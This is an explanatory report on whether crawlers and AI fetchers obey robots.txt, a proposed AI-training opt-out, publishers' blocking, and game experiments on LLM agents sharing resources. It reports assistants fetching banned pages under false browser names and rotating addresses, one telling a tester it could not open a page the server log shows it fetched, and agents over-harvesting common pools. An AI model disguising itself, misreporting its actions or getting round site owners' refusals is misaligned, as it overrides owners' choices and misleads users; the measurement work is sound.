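A crawler that follows the standard first looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. It then compares the address of each page with the paths in that group and follows the rule with the longest matching path. If no path matches, it may fetch the page.

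| Crawler | Page | May it fetch the page? |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | /news/today | No, its own group bans the whole site |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | /archive/free/1998 | No, because it ignores the asterisk group |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | /news/today | Yes, no rule matches |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | /archive/1998 | No |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | /archive/free/1998 | Yes, the longer path wins |

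The crawler itself has to apply the rules in robots.txt, since they are "not a form of access authorization", according to the standard. A site with no robots.txt file is open to every crawler. To keep out AI companies but not search engines, a site's owner has to learn the name of each AI crawler and add it to the file.

### Pages in exchange for visitors

For most of the web's history, site owners had reason to let crawlers in because search engines sent them readers in return. One way to judge whether a company still does this is to divide the number of pages it crawls by the number of visitors it sends back.

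Suppose the newspaper earns 2 cents in advertising from each visitor and pays a hundredth of a cent to serve a page to a crawler. It breaks even if a crawler fetches 200 pages for each visitor it sends. A search engine that fetches 10 pages per visitor costs the newspaper a tenth of a cent and brings in 2 cents. An AI company that fetches 1,000 pages per visitor costs it 10 cents and also brings in 2 cents.

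The ratio is only a rough guide. It leaves out readers who never visit because a chatbot has already answered their question. It also combines crawling for search with crawling for training, and misses visitors whose app does not reveal where they came from.

Publishers are already responding to the loss of visitors by reconsidering registration walls, which make people sign up before they can read (Guaglione, 2026, *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls*). Such walls would keep out many crawlers, but also people who only want to read one article.

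### A test with stricter and stricter rules

Kim and colleagues, at Duke University, collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025. The traffic included 130 bots that gave a recognisable name. The test of compliance took place on just one of these sites, which they chose because so many bots visited it. They used four versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks:

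- The original file blocked only two error pages and a secure area.
- The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. This "crawl delay" is a common instruction but not part of the standard.
- The third limited bots to one section of the site.
- The fourth banned them from the whole site.

At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, including those of Google, Bing and Baidu.

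A bot's score on the delay rule is the share of its waits between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Its score on the single-section rule is the share of its requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt. The total ban permits only robots.txt, so a bot that opens the file once and then fetches nine pages scores 10%. The table averages the scores for each type of bot, giving more weight to busier bots.

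| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (fetch pages for a user) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers (collect training data) | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Traditional search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| SEO crawlers (help sites rank higher in search) | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Fetchers (such as Facebook's link previews) | 93% | 28% | 38% |
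| Intelligence gatherers | 81% | 37% | 9% |
| Headless browsers (run without a visible window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Other | 49% | 12% | 2% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter instructions. That is true of the averages, but bots often scored well on the instruction to wait 30 seconds between requests for reasons unrelated to robots.txt. Many already waited that long before the instruction was added. Slack's image bot, for example, scored 98% on the delay without opening the file during that part of the test, and scored zero on the other two instructions.

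However, when the study compared each bot with its own behaviour under the original file, more bots responded to the ban than to the delay. Of the 27 bots tested, six showed a statistically significant increase in compliance when the file asked for a delay, and twelve did when it banned them from the site. Some of the twelve changed only slightly. Go-http-client, a general-purpose download tool, had a statistically significant improvement but still scored only 1% for compliance.

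The scores for individual AI bots differ even more than those for the groups:

| Bot | Company promises to obey robots.txt? | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
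| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Four of the five bots whose companies promise to obey the file obeyed it completely under the total ban. An earlier, smaller study that Kim and colleagues cite found the same pattern among the seven AI bots that visited its site. The six that had promised to respect robots.txt did so, and the only one that didn't was Bytespider, which had made no promise.

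Applebot, the apparent exception, may have been following the rules for Googlebot. According to Apple's guide for site owners, it does this when a site's robots.txt names Googlebot but not Applebot. The last two versions of the robots.txt file let Googlebot visit nearly everything.

OpenAI's two bots are harder to explain. They obeyed the total ban completely but mostly ignored the limit to one section. They may have handled the combination of "Allow" and "Disallow" badly, or they may have been slow to notice that the file had changed. The test cannot separate these explanations, because each stricter file came after a milder one and a slow bot would look more obedient as time went on. (ChatGPT-User is also a user-triggered fetcher, so it is open to argument whether robots.txt applies to it.)

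The low score for traditional search engines also calls for caution. Kim and colleagues list five search engine crawlers individually, and four of them scored at least 93% under the total ban. Other crawlers, possibly including some that the robots.txt file had exempted, must have pulled the group's average down to 19%.

### How can a bot comply if it rarely checks the file?

Kim and colleagues state in their abstract that AI search crawlers "rarely check robots.txt at all". On a different measurement, however, these crawlers scored 90% on the crawl-delay rule and 67% on the single-section rule, among the higher figures in the study.

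Kim and colleagues measured how often bots checked robots.txt on three other sites, where the file blocked only an error page and a secure area. They divided each bot's visits into periods of between 12 hours and a week, and counted it as a regular checker only if it opened the file in every period. Even with week-long periods, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers met this standard. A bot that visits once a fortnight would fail it even if it read the file on every visit.

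Kim and colleagues also counted each bot equally when they measured checking, whereas busy bots dominated the compliance scores. An AI search crawler that made few requests and never opened the file would therefore lower the average for checking much more than the average for compliance. And a company can download the file once and share it among several crawlers, so a crawler could obey rules that it never appeared to read. Kim and colleagues could not tell from outside whether this was happening.

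They also name 11 bots that skipped the file during at least one stage of the strict test, none of which is an AI search crawler. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that many AI search crawlers re-check the file too seldom to notice changes quickly. Google's guidance, which other companies often follow, is to check every 24 hours, but a crawler may keep collecting pages for more than a week after a site owner bans it.

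*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that a firm called ScalePost tracked more than 50 publishers' sites for 30 days. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million checks, or up to 1,000 per site per day, and one check can cover thousands of pages, so the low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the crawlers neglected the file. However, the average could hide a crawler that never checks, and it doesn't show whether the crawlers followed the rules they read.

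### Crawlers that hide or borrow a name

These measurements mainly cover crawlers that identify themselves. Any bot can present itself as an ordinary web browser, which makes it hard to distinguish from a human visitor. Bots that gave a recognisable name made only 42% of the visits that Kim and colleagues recorded. The rest came from people and an unknown number of anonymous bots. Headless browsers, which scrapers often use to avoid identifying themselves, had a compliance score of just 1% under the total ban. A company that obeyed robots.txt with its official crawler but collected the forbidden pages with an anonymous one would still have perfect measured compliance.

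A bot can also pretend to be a trusted crawler. The robots.txt files in the test gave Googlebot special access, so a scraper calling itself Googlebot might avoid suspicion. Kim and colleagues looked for bots that sent over 90% of their traffic from one network and a little from others, and found 18 that somebody may have impersonated. Few of the visits were suspicious. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits came from an unexpected network. For Baidu's crawler, 381 of 15,132 did, but most of the networks involved belong to Chinese telecoms companies that Baidu might itself use. The university filtered out some suspected impostors before they reached its sites, so other sites may see many more. Impostors that ignore robots.txt also make the real crawler look less obedient than it is.

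Many other measurements come from companies, such as Cloudflare, that sell tools for detecting or blocking bots. These companies see far more traffic than a university does, but they gain customers when crawlers look dangerous. Kim and colleagues sold no such product, but their data come from one busy site in early 2025 and may not show how crawlers treat, for example, a newspaper in late 2026.

### One signal for AI training

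On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to support a shared way for websites to opt out of AI training. An Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, wrote the proposal and submitted it to the IETF as a draft. It contains this example, which Rijo (2026) reproduces in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
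Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line, which normally names a crawler, here names a purpose, and any participating company should apply the rules below it to its AI training. The second line is a request not to train on anything on the site. The third makes an exception for the press kit, because the rule with the longer path takes precedence, as in an ordinary robots.txt file.

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts a purpose where a crawler's name normally goes, which has the practical advantage of leaving the format of robots.txt unchanged. The IETF's own working group had planned to add a new kind of line, which reads "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in Search Engine Land's example. Existing crawlers would need new code to read such a line. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that Google's software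 discards any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise.

A participating company now has to decide both whether to fetch each page and whether to train on it. Suppose the newspaper from the earlier example adds Kelley's three lines to its file. ClaudeBot may still fetch today's news, because nothing in the asterisk group forbids it, but the newspaper has asked Anthropic not to train on the pages ClaudeBot fetches.

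Rules for all crawlers do not apply to the new signal because, as Sasson explains, the asterisk group never matches the new name. A site that already bans all crawlers must still add the new group to state a preference about training.

The companies have committed themselves to different dates, and the signal will have different side effects at each of them.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | What else changes |
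|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | It adds a separate choice about grounding and retires its older opt-outs, NoArchive and NoCache |
| Google | "Early 2027" | The signal also keeps a site's pages out of grounding for Gemini, its AI model, unless the owner sets that separately |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Its existing crawler controls remain |
| Anthropic | No date, though work has begun | Nothing announced |

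Grounding means retrieving web pages when somebody asks a question, so that the AI's answer can draw on them. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) notes that a site owner who wants to block training but still appear in Gemini's answers has to write an extra rule for Google. Microsoft's controls treat training and grounding as separate choices. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that sites can choose either or both "while remaining eligible for Bing search results".

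Microsoft's change also puts some existing opt-outs at risk. Rijo reports that sites relying on NoArchive or NoCache will lose their protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new controls. (Abu-Fadel gives the date as 1 February.)

### What the signal leaves out

The signal covers only training. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that it gives site owners no equivalent way to state a preference about search. That omission is striking because Google and Microsoft, which both support the signal, account for almost the entire web search market and could have made it simple for owners to allow search but refuse training. The signal also doesn't cover grounding, although, according to Cooper, the industry's attention has moved from training to how AI products use pages afterwards.

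The signal also does not reduce the load on a server. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* stresses that the signal governs how companies use content, not whether their bots can fetch it.

A site owner cannot see a breach. The server's log shows that a company fetched a page for its search index, but not whether it also trained on that page. In the repeated game, honesty is the better strategy, even for a patient player, only if cheating has some chance of being caught. Here that chance depends on leaks, lawsuits or a model reproducing a page word for word. A public promise makes exposure more damaging, but it doesn't make exposure more likely.

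### Objections from publishers

Alex Springer, the technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Robots.txt has always worked this way, letting crawlers fetch whatever it doesn't forbid, but the stakes were lower when saying nothing usually led to a listing in a search engine. The owner of a small site who has never heard of the signal won't state a preference about training, and a company could take that silence as consent, whether or not it legally counts as consent.

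Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, calls the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying data from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. I think this is the most serious practical objection.

A company could keep its own crawler away from an article and still train on a copy in someone else's dataset without breaking any promise it has made. Meta, whose crawler was among the busiest on the Duke sites, has not committed to obeying robots.txt.

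Springer also says that four companies backing a draft before the IETF has reviewed it is "the antithesis" of the standards process. Anyone can submit a draft, and Cooper notes that people submit more than 1,000 a year. This one matters because the four companies could make it the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides, if they deploy it and site owners rewrite their files to match.

The companies argue that the present system is too much work for site owners. OpenAI says that owners have had to "identify individual crawlers and maintain separate rules" for each provider, and Google and Microsoft make almost the same argument. Kim and colleagues, who have no stake in the proposal, also describe keeping track of crawlers' names as a heavy burden. With the new signal, if a participating company launched a crawler under a new name, the owner's preference about training would already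 apply to it. Even Bannister grants that the signal has some value as one more control among many.

### Where the standard stands

When Phillips wrote on 28 November 2026, the proposal was still one person's draft, with no formal status at the IETF and no means of enforcement. It will expire on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley renews it or the IETF's AI Preferences working group takes it up.

That group has been working on the same problem since it was chartered in January 2025 (IETF, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, 2025). It divided the work into two drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the terms, and its latest version dates from September. Cooper reports that the group has nearly settled what "AI training" means and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search", but is still arguing about grounding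 and other uses that come after training. Kelley's proposal uses the group's definition of training.

The second draft, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), sets out how a site would use the "Content-Usage" line to attach those preferences to its pages. It was due to expire in May 2026, and Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* listed it as lapsed in August. Working groups can revive a lapsed draft, and Cooper suggests that this group could add Kelley's idea to it. Until the group decides, site owners who want to refuse AI training have a signal that four companies have promised to read. When the plan was announced, none of the four had confirmed that it was honouring the signal.

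## Do agents acting for a user follow the same rules?

The companies behind the new training signal disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person asks an AI product to look at a page. Anthropic says its user-triggered fetcher obeys the file, OpenAI withdrew its commitment to obey it in December 2025, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it. The disagreement is about whether such a fetcher is more like a browser or a crawler.

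### Browser or crawler?

A browser loads whatever page its user opens without checking robots.txt, and few people would want a site's owner to be able to stop it with a text file. If someone pastes an article's address into a chatbot and asks for a summary, that person chose the page and the software only retrieved it. Google gives this as the reason its fetchers ignore robots.txt. Like the chatbot's user, readers with ad blockers get the page without seeing the ads that pay for it, and robots.txt does not apply to their browsers.

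Publishers reply that they can offer free pages only because visits bring in money, and that a fetcher takes the text without the user visiting the page. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* gives figures from TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for charging and controlling bots. In the first half of 2026, European sites in TollBit's sample received one visitor from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots of all kinds. The number of bot visits per visitor rose from 150 in the first quarter to 227 in the second.

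They also object to the scale of agent traffic. The cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about eighty-fold (7,851%) in a year (Fortune, 2026). Training crawlers still accounted for 67.5% of AI traffic, so these agents were a minority.

To test both arguments, suppose a woman asks an assistant which family tent to buy. It fetches 40 pages before answering, and she then clicks one link. Without the assistant, she would have read three pages on three sites. The table uses the newspaper's figures from the previous section, where each visitor brings in 2 cents of advertising revenue and each page costs a hundredth of a cent to serve.

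| | She reads the pages herself | The assistant fetches them |
|---|---|---|
| **Pages served** | 3 | 40 |
| **Advertising income** | 6 cents | 2 cents |
| **Cost of serving pages** | 0.03 cents | 0.40 cents |
| **Left for the sites** | 5.97 cents | 1.60 cents |

The sites lose a total of 4.37 cents, more than 90% of it from the two missing visits. The extra load matters much less, at least for pages that are cheap to serve.

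Whether the assistant counts as a crawler depends more on who chose the pages than on the number of requests, since a browser may send dozens of requests to display one page with its images and scripts. The woman did not choose any of the 40 pages. The original 1994 text on robots.txt described robots as programs that move through many pages by following links, and an assistant that goes from one tent review to the next fits that description fairly well. The comparison with a browser is therefore convincing when a user pastes in an address, but much weaker when the user asks an open-ended question.

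The publishers' argument also has a weakness, because they would lose just as much income if the assistant read robots.txt and found that all 40 pages were open to it. Lost income is a good reason to let owners refuse or charge fetchers, but it doesn't show that a rule written for crawlers already covers fetchers.

### What the companies promise

| Company | Fetcher | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
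| Anthropic | Claude-User | Obeys it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Google | User-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent | They "generally ignore" it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |

OpenAI changed its position on 9 December 2025. Its documentation had applied robots.txt to all three of its main bots, including ChatGPT-User. According to PPC Land, the marketing consultant Pieter Serraris noticed that the new version mentioned only the search and training crawlers. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its actions. PPC Land takes this to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file, but the wording also allows OpenAI to obey it in some cases, so a site's owner cannot tell from the documentation what to expect.

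Site owners can easily misjudge what a robots.txt ban achieves. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that some sites ban both ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler. OpenAI honours the ban on the search crawler, so these sites disappear from ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch their pages.

Google formally extended its exemption to agents on 20 March 2026, when it added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, PPC Land reports. Google publishes a separate file of Google-Agent's internet addresses, so site owners can recognise the agent and refuse it if they want to.

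Anthropic makes the strongest commitment of the four. A site can stop Anthropic's system from retrieving its pages to answer a user's question by banning Claude-User in robots.txt. The company also says that its bots will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. However, a separate document covers Claude-Agent, Anthropic's name for the browsers that Claude operates to complete tasks. Claude's workarounds on real websites suggest that a promise about those browsers would be harder to keep than one about a fetcher.

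### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawling. Cloudflare had registered new web domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in their robots.txt files and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained details from their pages. Cloudflare also reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's named bots, requests arrived from changing networks, labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated 3 to 6 million of these requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

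Perplexity replied that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed the millions of requests to it, and that they came from Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally.

Perplexity's two replies answer different charges. If a fetcher is like a browser, ignoring robots.txt may be reasonable. But this wouldn't justify returning under a false name after a site had blocked the real one, because by then the owner has refused access rather than just stated a preference. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained the banned pages, but it doesn't show who sent the millions of other requests. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in making the accusation.

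### A trap for twelve assistants

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a simple test of what assistants do when a user gives them an address:

1. The testers put 24 secret pages on a small website that they run, two for each of 12 assistants. No other page linked to them, so only an assistant that received the address in a chat would find them.
2. They used robots.txt to ban one page in each pair.
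3. They gave every page its own reference number.
4. They pasted each address into the assistant's chat by hand and asked for a summary and the reference number.
5. They checked the server's log to see who had fetched the page and under what name, and looked up where the requests came from.

Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity left the banned page alone.

| Assistant | How it presented itself | Fetched the banned page? |
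|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Its fetcher's own name | No |
| Mistral | Its fetcher's own name | Yes |
| Gemini | "Google", without naming a known crawler | Yes |
| Meta AI | A different name from the one Meta documents for this purpose | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | An ordinary Chrome browser, through a scraping company called Diffbot | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok, Kimi | Ordinary browsers | Yes |
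| ERNIE (Baidu) | Various names, some of them false | Yes |

The results only partly match the companies' policies. Gemini did what Google says its fetchers do, and Claude did what Anthropic promised. But Perplexity obeyed a file that it claims the right to ignore. ChatGPT did the same if the test took place after OpenAI changed its documentation, but Search Engine World doesn't give the test's date.

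This was also the easiest case for the companies to defend, because a person had chosen each page. The false names are harder to excuse than fetching the pages. Grok responded to a single prompt with requests from 17 internet addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, each under the name of a Mac browser. Kimi used ten addresses and at one point gave its operating system as a version of Windows that doesn't exist. There is no reason for a person's own browser to switch between addresses like this or to name a false operating system. A site owner who checked the log would see what looked like several readers in different countries, even though all the requests came from one person's question.

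The assistants' own accounts were unreliable too. Perplexity told the tester it could not open a page, but the server log recorded that it had fetched the page. Researchers therefore need server records to check whether agents respect a site owner's wishes.

The test covered one website in a single round, so it can't measure how often an assistant obeys robots.txt. An assistant that obeyed it half the time would have had an even chance of appearing obedient.

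### What TollBit's percentages count

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers fetchers on many more sites, using data from 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, for the first half of the year. It counts any request for an address that robots.txt bans as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's policy, so it includes requests that OpenAI openly reserves the right to make.

The best-known figure from the report is 15%, but news accounts differ on what it measures. Search Engine Journal describes it as the share of AI page fetchers that reached banned addresses on European sites. *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, describes it as the share of AI bots' requests to European and North American sites combined that went to banned pages. These measures could give very different results. If three of 20 fetchers each opened one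 banned page, 15% of the fetchers would have broken the rule, but if the 20 had made a million requests in total, only three in a million requests would have gone to banned pages.

TollBit's earlier reports counted requests, which makes the second description plausible. The other figures measure different things again:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nearly half, for each of ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot | Of the European sites that named the bot in a ban, the share where it reached a banned page |
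| 54% for ChatGPT-User, 48% for Bytespider, 42% for PerplexityBot | Recorded cases on European sites in which the bot went to a page that was off limits to it, as Darth Sahara describes them |
| 9% in Europe, 26% in North America | Sites that ban Claude-User |
| 13% in Europe, 26% in North America | Sites that ban Perplexity-User |
| Nearly three times | How much more often bots ignored the instructions of the median European site than those of the median North American one |

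The figures for Claude-User and Perplexity-User measure what site owners ask for, not how the fetchers behave. A fetcher that few sites ban has few chances to break a ban, so a low count of bypasses may only mean owners have not heard of the fetcher.

The same effect makes bypass rates harder to compare over time. Suppose a fetcher never reads robots.txt. If site owners ban it from 10% of the pages it wants, 10% of its requests will be bypasses. If they later raise that share to 40%, the bypass rate will also rise to 40%, even though the fetcher behaves the same way. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reported that bypasses rose from 3.3% of AI bots' requests at the end of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday gives 30% for the last quarter of 2025. New bans could explain part of that increase.

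A count of sites has the opposite problem, because a single request puts a site on the list. If a fetcher requested a banned page once in every 1,000 visits, a site it visited 700 times would still have about an even chance of recording a bypass. This could explain how ChatGPT-User passed the trap-page test but was recorded reaching banned pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. Impostors using its name could also have caused some of the bypasses.

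The gap between Europe and North America is uncertain as well. Digiday reports that neither Cloudflare nor DataDome, another company that sells bot blocking, sees the gap in its own data. TollBit's co-founder suggests that it exists because AI companies want text in Europe's many languages. A researcher at the news media association INMA says the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers could also explain it.

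### How sites responded in autumn 2026

Site owners who do not trust robots.txt can have their servers refuse requests. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, advises them to answer most user-triggered fetchers with a 403, the standard code for a refusal. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found that 23.8% of crawler requests in September received a deliberate 403. In total, 38.1% of requests failed with a 403 or another error in the same family, such as a missing page, up from 33.1% in January.

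For domains that join Cloudflare from 15 September, it blocks agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, but allows search crawlers. Its new settings sort bots by what they do, and Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* puts chat fetchers such as ChatGPT-User in the same "Agent" category as models that drive a browser. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows that the owner wanted a person to see the page. It accepts that an agent acts for somebody, but gives more weight to the fact that no person visits the page.

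Individual publishers are also blocking bots. News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, found that about a fifth of its web traffic over six months was not human. Tobitt (2026), in *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months*, reports that the company blocks 6% of its total traffic as bad bots.

Most of the web remains open, however. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% let all ten in. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of the 10,000 most popular websites in November. Of the 6,368 sites whose files it retrieved, 16.8% banned OpenAI's training crawler, and far fewer banned fetchers that act for a user.

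Blocking can also hurt the site. A study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, cited by PPC Land, found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of banning AI crawlers in robots.txt. The study concerned crawlers, so the effect of refusing fetchers may differ.

### What blocking does to honest agents

A server that blocks agents by name stops only those that give their real name, and many do not. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not disclose to third parties by default that they were AI. In its 2025 report, TollBit said that Perplexity's Comet browser appeared to load pages from the user's computer when it automated a task. The site received a home internet address and the name of an ordinary Chrome browser.

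Detection tools do not yet close this gap. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven AI browsing agents against Cloudflare's bot detection, which recognised only one. The paper's own system recognised all seven from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Sites could get much better at spotting disguised agents, but developers could train agents to behave more like people.

For now, identifying itself can make an agent worse at its job. Suppose a quarter of online shops refuse agents that identify themselves, and a user wants to compare prices at ten shops. If the refusals are independent, the agent has only about a 6% chance of getting into all ten. An agent that passes for a person could check every one. The user sees which agent finished the task but probably never learns whether each one identified itself.

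Cloudflare's new rules weaken one of the rewards for bots that identify themselves honestly. It used to let all verified bots through by default, but verification now only makes a bot eligible for access, and the site's settings for its category determine whether it gets in. On a new site's pages with advertising, Cloudflare blocks both verified agents and the impostors it recognises, but lets in impostors it fails to recognise. Cloudflare calls the loss of trusted status across the more than 20% of web domains it serves "a deterrent with teeth", but this deters only agents that it can catch and that would otherwise have had access.

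Agents that identify themselves honestly still have an advantage on sites that want their visits. A shop that hopes to sell to an agent's user can admit ChatGPT-User after checking its IP address against the list OpenAI publishes, or rely on signed identities where both sides support them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* that 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September with a bill that would require AI scraping bots to identify themselves. Such a law would remove the advantage of disguise only if sites or regulators could detect the agents that ignored it.

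## Do language-model agents cooperate over shared resources?

Web traffic rarely shows whether a company or a language model decided to ignore a site owner's wishes. Experiments with games avoid this problem because the model makes every choice. Recent models that aim to maximise their own score nearly always defect in games that last a single round. They cooperate much more when they will meet the same partner again or can agree on a binding contract.

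### A lake that refills itself

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents, all copies of one model, share a fishing lake. Every month, each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers. A run counts as a survival if the fish last twelve months.

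| Month | Each agent takes 10: fish before and after | Each agent takes 12: fish before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 100, 40 |
| 2 | 100, 50 | 80, 20 |
| 3 | 100, 50 | 40, 0 |

Agents that each take 10 tons of fish a month can keep fishing indefinitely and have 120 tons each after a year, but agents that each take 12 tons a month get only 32 tons each before the fish run out.

A single greedy agent gains only if the others catch less. If it takes 15 tons while the other four stay at 10, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30, which is too little for everyone's usual catch in the fourth month. If the others cut back to 8.75 tons each, the stock survives and the greedy agent catches 50% more than it would under equal shares. It then profits in the same way as the bully Axelrod describes.

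Most models from 2024 did badly at preserving a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery and two similar scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, five times each. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Eight of the smaller or older models never preserved it, and four of those used it up in the first month of every run. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced most of these results, including that larger models did better.

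Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight more than greed, because most models could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did made survival much more likely. Discussion also reduced overuse by 21%. But the norms agents agreed on were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the others persuaded it to take less.

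### Do newer models do better?

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) ran a similar game with four agents and a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o survived in every run. GPT-4o had survived only about half the time in GovSim, so this game must be easier. Borah's agents also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool, so an agent that takes another $3 gains one point but immediately loses three quarters of a point, whereas a GovSim agent keeps the whole gain.

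Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, stayed closer to the original fishery but added a rule that each agent needs seven units of fish a round. Eight newer models played it, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The fishery lasted all twelve rounds, with at least one agent still active, in 72.5% of runs. That is probably an improvement on the 2024 results, but more than a quarter of runs failed even though the lake could easily feed every agent.

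Borah also gave one agent more power than the rest. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" does the same and can take everything that remains. The table gives the share of runs that survived.

| Model | Four equals | Three workers and a boss | Three peasants and a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
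| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Greed does not fully explain these collapses. Four equal GPT-5 agents earned about 231 points each. A group with a king earned only 185 in total, so the king would have earned less than an equal agent even if it had kept every point. Such failures matter for the internet, where one agent may have far more machines and bandwidth than others using the same site.

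### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would contribute to a common pool. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute any number of them. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven agents shared one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens from each token it contributed.

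Before contributing, the agents chose between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members could reward or punish one another, and each received 20 extra tokens for this. A member could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round. The prompt did not give them a goal.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share that free rode (gave 5 or less) |
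|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first four models answer directly, while the others produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

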